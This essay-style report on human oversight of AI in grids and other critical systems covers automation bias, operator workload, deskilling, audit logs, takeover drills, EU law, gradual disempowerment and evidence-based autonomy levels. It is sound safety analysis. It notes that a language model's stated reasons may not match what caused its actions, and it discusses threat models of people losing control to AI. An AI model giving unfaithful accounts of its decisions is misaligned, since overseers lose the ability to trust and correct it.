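Bainbridge argued from earlier studies, and later evidence supports only part of the argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, although they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. This is worrying for grid operators, whose work is mostly diagnosis and planning rather than hand-eye coordination.

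### Trusting a wrong recommendation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that announced problems and recommended actions, and others had only the gauges. When the computer failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges were accurate and contradicted it.

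Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. An expert who has to approve an AI's decisions may therefore miss many of its errors.

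Unlike radiologists, grid operators can test an AI's proposal in a power-flow solver before accepting it. This protects them only if they have time to run the test and read the result.

### How long it takes to take over

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took the controls almost at once, but they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Within a minute, their actions had stalled the aircraft, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned about half a minute later. The pilots never understood the situation, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

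Takeover times also vary widely from person to person. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed around the average would leave the slowest drivers without enough time. The slowest response took longer than the 24 seconds in which Spain's grid collapsed.

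Bainbridge argued that when a failure unfolds within seconds, an automatic system must respond reliably, and that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. German nuclear rules similarly require automatic systems to control the accidents a plant is designed to withstand for the first 30 minutes, so that staff have time to work out what has happened. A grid fallback should likewise stabilize the grid and give people some time before they take over.

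### Do skills fade when an AI does the work?

The best-known recent evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they still did without AI.

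This is a large drop after very little exposure, in doctors who averaged 28 years of experience. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the rate. But Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation could also explain some of the drop. It found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skills in this way.

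A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
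| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the doctors in their own trial had stopped completely. Doctors may become less attentive while they alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it.

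If so, the danger for a control room is greatest just after the AI fails, when staff have had no time to readjust. Both studies are also too short to show what happens over a career. The doctors kept performing the procedure throughout, whereas a dispatcher who hands over switching to an AI may stop doing it altogether.

### The arithmetic of attention

Approval protects a system only if people have time to check what they approve. The number of people needed is:

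people = (proposals per hour × minutes per check) / 60

If an AI proposes a switching plan every five minutes and each check takes four minutes, checking takes 48 minutes of every hour. That is nearly a full-time job for one person. Operators have other work, so suppose one operator can spend 30 minutes an hour on checks:

| Proposals per hour | Time available for each | Share the operator can check properly |
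|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 minutes | All |
| 12 | 2.5 minutes | 63% |
| 60 | 30 seconds | 13% |
| 720 | 2.5 seconds | 1% |

Approval starts to become a formality above 7.5 proposals an hour. Above that rate, the operator has to delay the AI or approve plans without checking them, and delays are much easier for a manager to notice. Zhang and colleagues see the same problem in grid scheduling, where a dispatcher would have to understand a plan and act on it within each 15-minute cycle. They suggest checkpoints at selected stages instead. Any request to relax a limit would be a sensible checkpoint.

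Rare errors make this worse. If one proposal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the operator sees 12 an hour, a serious error comes up about once every ten eight-hour shifts. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so a good record is weak evidence of careful checking. How long each approval takes and how many known errors people catch are better evidence. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display. A utility could similarly insert faulty proposals, with software that blocks any the operator approves. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so staff should know that some errors are tests.

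If a utility doesn't have enough people to approve each action, it would do better to have them approve limits at the start of each shift and let the AI act within those limits (bounded action). Everyone would then at least know which decisions nobody had checked.

AI can also reduce the amount people have to read. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation by Kroposki from a US national laboratory, gives the example of a control room that receives 1,000 alarms an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each. It proposes a language-model assistant to sort through them. If the assistant grouped an hour's alarms into ten problems, the operator would have six minutes for each. However, an operator who sees only the AI's summary can't tell what it left out, so the most serious alarms should also reach the operator through a separate system with fixed rules. Bainbridge cites a similar suggestion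 from 1977, which was to show the main readings on directly wired displays and the details on computer screens.

### Explanations and records that people can check

An explanation can make oversight worse if it persuades operators without helping them judge whether the AI is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A more useful explanation makes a claim that the operator can test. The claim "this plan makes the grid safer" is hard to check in two minutes, but a solver can confirm in seconds that if line A fails, line B will carry 118 MW against a limit of 120 MW.

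A readable copy of a controller can also mislead engineers. The decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted to their neural network chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. In the rest, an engineer using the tree to explain the network would have explained an action the network didn't prefer. The tree also relied on different measurements, so even where the two agreed, it might not have shown why the network preferred that action. A utility that wants readable rules should let the tree control the grid, with the usual limits, instead of leaving the network in control and using the tree to explain it.

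After an incident, investigators need to know what information the AI had. Power companies already record the exact order in which relays and breakers operate. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar record for language-model agents, containing the input data, the documents the agent retrieved, the model version and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). Engineers with this record have a much better chance of reproducing the decision and testing whether a change in one reading would have altered it. The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what caused its action.

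Few companies seem ready for such an investigation. In October 2026, an expert told Utility Dive that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). This is one person's judgement, but regulators also lack basic information. On 17 September, New York's utility regulator voted to make companies report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model each system contains, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The regulator can use these reports to decide where to look, but not to find out why a system made a particular decision.

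### Switching the AI off on purpose

Zhang and colleagues recommend regular drills in which a utility withdraws the agent and tests whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time. They would make these drills a condition for keeping the higher levels of autonomy, because people's skills could fade without any change in the AI's performance figures.

Drills should be timed until the countermeasure takes effect. In the Swiss emergency of 2003, the phone call to Rome came within the 15-minute limit, but the cut in imports came too late. A drill based on that emergency would have counted as a success if it had ended with the call.

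Operators can practise rare emergencies in a simulator and ordinary operation on the real grid. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for emergencies should teach general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as set responses. Staff should also sometimes practise without the AI's displays and summaries, because these may fail when the AI does.

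A few successful drills are weak evidence that crews can take over. If crews pass ten in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, which a company could reach in about a year if ten crews each held a drill every two months. Drills cost money, and Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A utility that expects AI to reduce its staff costs should subtract the cost of drills from the expected savings.

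### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. Developers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Companies that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

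The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, including those for critical infrastructure, and that the human oversight requirements have not changed. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* ("EU Delays High-Risk AI Rules to December 2027, but They Still Burden European Firms"), a Korean news report (송, 2026), gives an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 a year per system. That could matter to a small company, but it is little compared with the cost of staffing a control room day and night.

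The Act leaves gaps that a grid manager has to fill. It does not limit how many decisions one person may supervise, and it does not require drills with the AI switched off. Software that only lowers the cost of dispatch might not count as a safety component, although it could if its failure would endanger people. The Act also requires a safe way to stop the system, but one may not exist. A grid needs another controller to take over, and stopping aerosol injection suddenly would be dangerous.

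### When withdrawal becomes unaffordable

A utility can become unable to switch off its AI even if each step towards relying on it was reversible when taken. Suppose a grid can supply a peak of 10,000 MW under human control and 11,000 MW with an AI that runs the lines closer to their limits. Peak demand is 9,800 MW and grows by 2% a year. In the first year, the utility can switch off the AI without a shortage. After five years, peak demand has reached 10,820 MW, and switching off the AI would mean disconnecting 820 MW of customers at the peak. Meanwhile, the utility may have cancelled a new power line and stopped replacing dispatchers who retired. The title of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, indicates that New York's regulators have a similar worry.

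Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann of ARIA and colleagues extend this kind of argument to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, economies and governments need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, because a company or country that refuses may fall behind its competitors. The effects also reinforce one another. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that make workers easier to replace. People could permanently lose most of their influence without any AI disobeying an order or seizing power.

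On a power grid, this could happen almost unnoticed. A regulator that had lost its own engineers might have to ask the utility's AI whether that system was still necessary.

One good objection to the disempowerment argument is that people can depend on a technology without losing control of it. Cities could not give up electricity without a disaster, yet governments still regulate the companies that supply it. If AI systems do what their owners want, people could also use them to spot harmful trends and organize a response while people still have votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues describe how disempowerment could happen, but they do not establish how likely it is.

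The objection is convincing when people can still change the AI's goals or replace it with a competitor's AI. It is weaker if every supplier uses the same underlying model, or if nobody outside the company understands the system well enough to write different instructions. It also depends on people acting while their votes and property still give them power, but those who benefit from delay may have the most influence.

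A utility can protect its freedom to choose by keeping its grid data in a form that another supplier can use and employing engineers who can change the controller's goals. Each year, it should also calculate how much demand it would have to disconnect if it withdrew the AI, and how long restoring full supply would take. In the example, that calculation would have shown a shortfall of about 200 MW after two years, when the company still had time to build the line or train more dispatchers.

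## Setting the level of autonomy, with worked numbers

A utility that can still withdraw its AI can also raise or lower its autonomy from year to year. The manager can decide by comparing the current level with the next one up. Moving up is worthwhile on average if:

extra gain per year > extra chance of a serious failure per year × cost of the failure

Only the differences between advice and bounded action count. The gain from bounded action is the benefit that automatic action adds beyond what good advice already provides. People cause blackouts too, so if the AI prevented as many as it caused, the extra chance of a blackout would be zero.

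The full procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate what the next level would add each year.
2. Estimate the largest loss an error could cause, given the limits on the controller.
3. Divide the gain by the loss to find the break-even failure rate.
4. Check whether the evidence shows that the real rate is lower, especially in rare conditions.
5. If the loss could be permanent or has no clear ceiling, require more than break-even.

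### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a grid company expects bounded action to save £10 million a year more than approval does, and the worst error would be a blackout costing £2 billion. The break-even rate is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5% a year, so the company gains on average only if the change causes less than one extra blackout every 200 years.

The company can probably use a pilot to estimate the savings to within a factor of two. It may not know the failure rate to within a factor of a hundred, so the fourth step takes most of the work.

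### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI causes blackouts at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that *T* years pass without one is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* years without a blackout, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore:

3 / *T*

Medical researchers use the same formula, called the rule of three, for side effects that nobody has yet seen. If none of 300 patients has a particular reaction, up to 1% of future patients might still have it. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

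To show that its rate is below 0.5%, the grid company would need 600 clean years. The requirement falls sharply if limits on the AI's actions cap the loss at £20 million:

| | Loss not capped | Loss capped |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Largest loss | £2 billion | £20 million |
| Break-even rate | 0.5% a year | 50% a year |
| Clean years needed | 600 | 6 |

Tight limits usually reduce the gain as well. If they halved it to £5 million, the company would need 12 years, which is still feasible.

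The 95% standard is strict, but the uncapped case would be impractical even under a looser one. At 50% confidence, the company would still need 139 years without a blackout. A single blackout would raise the 95% requirement from 600 years to about 950.

The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes how drug regulators use the rule, warns that it can make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. One year without blackouts gives a bound of three blackouts a year, whether the controller is dangerous or excellent. The bound is that high because the company has little evidence, so the company can't conclude from it that the AI is dangerous.

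### Why calm years prove little

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that such calculations, when applied to self-driving cars, assume that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, and that neither the system nor its surroundings change in ways that matter. A company that retrains its AI every year may have only one year of evidence about the current version. The grid changes too, as new solar farms and data centres connect to it.

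A hundred grids could collect 600 years of experience in six calendar years, but copies of one model would share its blind spots.

The number of dangerous situations an AI has handled is more informative than the number of years it has run. If it has run for twenty years without failing but met only two severe storms, it has been tested in severe storms only twice. Two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78% per storm (at 95% confidence). Such faults can appear late. Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, but Dai and colleagues cite a recall, disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could make the cars pass stopped school buses.

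Imprecise records can make a controller look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a car's safety system should intervene. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if the records don't say which kind of failure occurred, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

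They also point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Grid operators have the same problem when they override an AI and nothing goes wrong, because the AI's plan might have been harmless or might have caused a blackout. Engineers should replay the plan in a simulator, and if it fails there, they should not count that year as clean.

### Evidence from the design

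Zhao and colleagues combine operating experience with what engineers know about a system before they test it, particularly about simple safety devices that they can check by conventional methods. An assessor often can't say exactly how likely each failure rate is, but may be able to justify one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this target". The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

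Suppose the grid company's engineers have studied the design and are 90% confident that the AI's chance of causing a blackout is at most 0.05% a year. By this method, they would need about 166 years without a blackout caused by the AI to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.5% a year. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example with a similar saving, in which prior evidence cut the test distance required without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

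If the engineers were 95% confident before they started, they would need no clean years. The conclusion would then rest entirely on their study of the design, so outsiders should examine that study at least as closely as the operating record.

The same applies to the £20 million cap. Six years without a serious error provide almost no evidence that the limits would hold during one. Suppose the AI makes one every five years on average. If the limits fail in 1% of those cases and allow a £2 billion blackout, the expected cost is about £8 million a year, which is less than the £10 million gain. If they fail in 2% of cases, the cost is about £12 million a year, and the company loses money. The company has to show that the limits work at least 98.5% of the time. Engineers can test this by deliberately sending bad commands to the device that enforces the limits, which is much easier than waiting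 for the AI to make mistakes.

### Permanent losses and the value of waiting

The break-even formula weighs the loss of a species against a gain in the same way as the loss of a week of electricity. But a mistaken decision to wait is often easier to correct than a mistaken decision to act. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) shows how to include this difference in a cost-benefit calculation.

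The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. In a version with invented numbers, clearing it now is worth £60 million. In ten years, scientists will know whether the standing forest is worth £100 million or £10 million, and both are equally likely. Clearing it then would be worth £50 million, because the owner would have lost ten years of farming.

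| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the forest for ever | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = £55 million |
| Clear it now | £60 million |
| Wait, then keep it if it is valuable and clear it if not | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = £75 million |

An owner who compared only the first two choices would clear the forest, but waiting is worth £15 million more than clearing. Economists call this difference the *quasi-option value*, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. An irreversible action therefore has to be worth more than waiting, which is a stricter test than breaking even.

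Waiting has a £15 million advantage only because the scientists will know more in ten years. A fisheries agency that delays automatic quotas should therefore run a trial in the meantime, because it would learn nothing just by waiting.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that people who delay may miss their best opportunity. While an agency spends five years perfecting a poison trap, feral cats may eat the last of the animals the trap was meant to protect. The OECD similarly notes that money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay may be irreversible too.

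### Losses without a clear ceiling

The second problem is that the expected yearly cost can depend heavily on the largest loss the manager includes. Suppose a £2 billion loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and every loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. The £2 billion loss adds £2 million to the expected yearly cost. The £20 billion and £200 billion losses each add another £2 million, so the total keeps growing as the manager includes larger losses. If each tenfold larger loss were a thousand times rarer instead, all the larger losses together would add only about £20,000.

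Statisticians call the first pattern *fat-tailed*. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about how a system works tends to produce fat tails, because nobody can learn the frequency of extreme disasters from limited experience. In his model, the expected harm grows without limit unless the economist assumes a ceiling on how bad a catastrophe can be, and the estimate then depends heavily on that ceiling.

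His illustrative figures, such as a 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming within about two centuries, were by his own account extremely crude. Later climate assessments have narrowed the likely range of warming from a given amount of CO2. The argument does not depend on those figures, and it gives managers another reason to cap losses. If a £20 million ceiling is reliable, they no longer need to know the odds of a £200 billion loss.

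Weitzman also asked whether his conclusion would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Critics raise the same objection to the *precautionary principle*, which in its common form holds that a threat of serious harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved the danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version forbids everything, including doing nothing, since every choice carries some risk. Refusing to automate voltage control, for example, would also be risky on a grid that can collapse in 24 seconds.

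Weitzman's answer was to judge each case by how much people know about it from theory and experience. This test is vague, but it separates power grids from aerosol injection. Engineers know the laws that govern a grid and have seen many failures, while nobody has seen sustained aerosol injection. Weitzman also asked how the worst outcomes of warming compare with those of remedies such as geoengineering, so his argument could support injection or oppose it. Even a good case for injection would not by itself justify letting an AI choose the amount.

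### A promotion schedule for energy systems

Break-even rates show how much evidence a manager needs, but not what kind. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a schedule for language-model agents in energy systems that requires a different kind of evidence for each promotion. The last column gives the closest of the four levels used here.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to reach it | Closest level here |
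|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing, because the company doesn't use it | None | None |
| A1, read-only | Find and read approved information | Engineers can trace every item to its source and replay the search | Below advice |
| A2, advisory | Also set up permitted kinds of problem and recommend solutions | The company can explain why operators accepted or rejected its advice | Advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also propose relaxing certain limits, without carrying out the change | In rare conditions, its choices reflect which limits matter most physically | Approval |
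| A4, bounded loop | Also act within limits on the grid's state and on how much capacity it may promise to others | It stays within the limits at every step and makes no conflicting promises | Bounded action |
| A5, supervised | Use all these permissions together | Staff have taken over successfully in drills covering rare conditions | Bounded action with wider permissions |

A4 includes the words "at every step" because a check of only the final state can miss an overload partway through a switching plan. For example, a plan to switch three lines might have a safe final state but overload a fourth line after the second switch. The grid might then never reach that final state.

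Zhang and colleagues don't accept hours of smooth operation as evidence that an agent should get more autonomy. They compare a level of autonomy to the setting on a protective relay, which engineers choose for particular conditions and test again when those conditions change. An agent that gains a new tool or accumulates memories would have to requalify.

The schedule has no equivalent of unsupervised action, but A4 could come close in practice. Zhang and colleagues would let an agent control voltage or batteries within limits over seconds to minutes, and call a person if it went outside those limits. When the agent acts over seconds, the person would arrive too late.

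The proposal is also untested and includes no numbers, but a company could use the rule of three to decide how many failure-free trials in rare conditions to require.

A level is too coarse to serve as a complete set of permissions. Dai and colleagues describe autonomy along six dimensions:

- what the system can act on
- whether it can make binding commitments
- how quickly it acts
- who can override it
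- how much its present actions restrict later choices
- how tight its limits are.

After a near miss, a manager could therefore slow an agent down or remove one of its switches instead of moving it to a lower level. Bilal and colleagues similarly propose that a company specify, for each level, how much an agent may do before it must stop and how to reverse a bad change.

### Arguments about full autonomy

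In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject the highest level of autonomy. After reviewing AI agents and the claims that companies and researchers make for them, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and they find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify those risks. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

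In 1980, US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews prepared for war until people compared several warning systems and realized there was no attack. This is good evidence for human checks, but only when people have a few minutes to make them.

Their position is narrower than the title suggests. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond set constraints. A cat trap that fires with nobody watching can't do that, so they could accept it, although it acts unsupervised in this report's terms. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. They want a ban on such systems with no end date, but they don't oppose autonomous AI in general. A manager could agree with both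 papers and still have to decide whether an AI may redispatch power stations without asking.

The opposing view is that delay also harms people. An inefficient grid burns extra fuel every year. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the argument that very capable AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast as their workload, and that an agent that takes over only part of the work is ineffective. Some evidence suggests that AI can run a coupled system better than people. Dai and colleagues cite a late-2025 laboratory study in which teams of AI agents had lower costs than human teams in the beer distribution game. But Sterman's simple ordering rule had already beaten human players by a wide margin, so the study does not show that the task needs AI.

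Delay does harm, but how much depends on which level of autonomy the manager is delaying. If advice would save 90 lives a year and automatic action would save 100, a manager who stays with advice for another year gives up 10 lives, not 100. The dispatchers in Hangzhou gained half an hour from an AI that could not operate any switches, which is evidence against the claim that partial use is ineffective. In Google's data centres, by contrast, staff found recommendations too laborious to follow, so staying with advice would have given up much more of the benefit.

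People who favor speed and people who favor caution can often agree on a staged rollout, because the company gets part of the savings while it gathers evidence. This works only if a failure in the first district can't spread to the rest of the grid.

### Levels for five uses

In the earlier data centre example, automatic cooling was worth about $194,000 a year. If the worst error could destroy $5 million of servers, the break-even failure rate would be 3.9% a year, and the company would need 77 years without a failure. If a fallback controller limited the loss to $100,000, the break-even rate would rise to almost two failures a year, and about 18 months without a failure would be enough.

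The other cases involve more judgement, because nobody has measured the failure rates. The levels below reflect the evidence as of December 2026.

| Use | Justified level | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Bounded action | Staff cannot keep up with the adjustments, and a conventional controller can take over | A test in which the fallback failed to keep the servers cool would lower it to approval |
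| Grid redispatch | Approval | Operators usually have minutes, and a solver can check each plan | More plans than staff can check would justify bounded action, if limits reliably capped the loss |
| Fishing quotas | Advice | The agency decides once a year, so automatic action adds almost nothing | Proof that slow decisions during the season cause overfishing would justify automatic closures |
| Lethal control of feral cats | Unsupervised action with a few doses per trap | Nobody can approve each shot at a remote site, and the number of doses caps the deaths | A vulnerable native animal that the trap mistakes for a cat would rule out unsupervised firing |
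| Aerosol injection | Advice, if governments ever start a programme | They have months to decide, and nobody can cap the harm with confidence | An agreed target, plus evidence that an automatic rule with small yearly corrections does less harm than political decisions |

The trap has the highest level of autonomy in the table, although it is one of the simplest machines. In the desert trial, about one shot in 25 hit the wrong animal. At that rate, a trap with ten doses would hit the wrong animal 0.4 times per refill on average. That may be acceptable if those animals belong to a common species, but it would be reckless where only 30 individuals of a species remain. In that case, a person should confirm each target from a photograph, even if many cats escape during the delay.

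The right level can also depend on the direction of the action. A fisheries agency could let an AI close a fishery but require a person to reopen it. A mistaken closure would lose the fleet a few days' income, whereas a mistaken opening could deplete the stock for years. A grid company could let an AI add reserve power on its own but not reduce it. Aerosol injection has no safe direction, because adding particles could disrupt rainfall and cutting them sharply would let the warming they had masked return.
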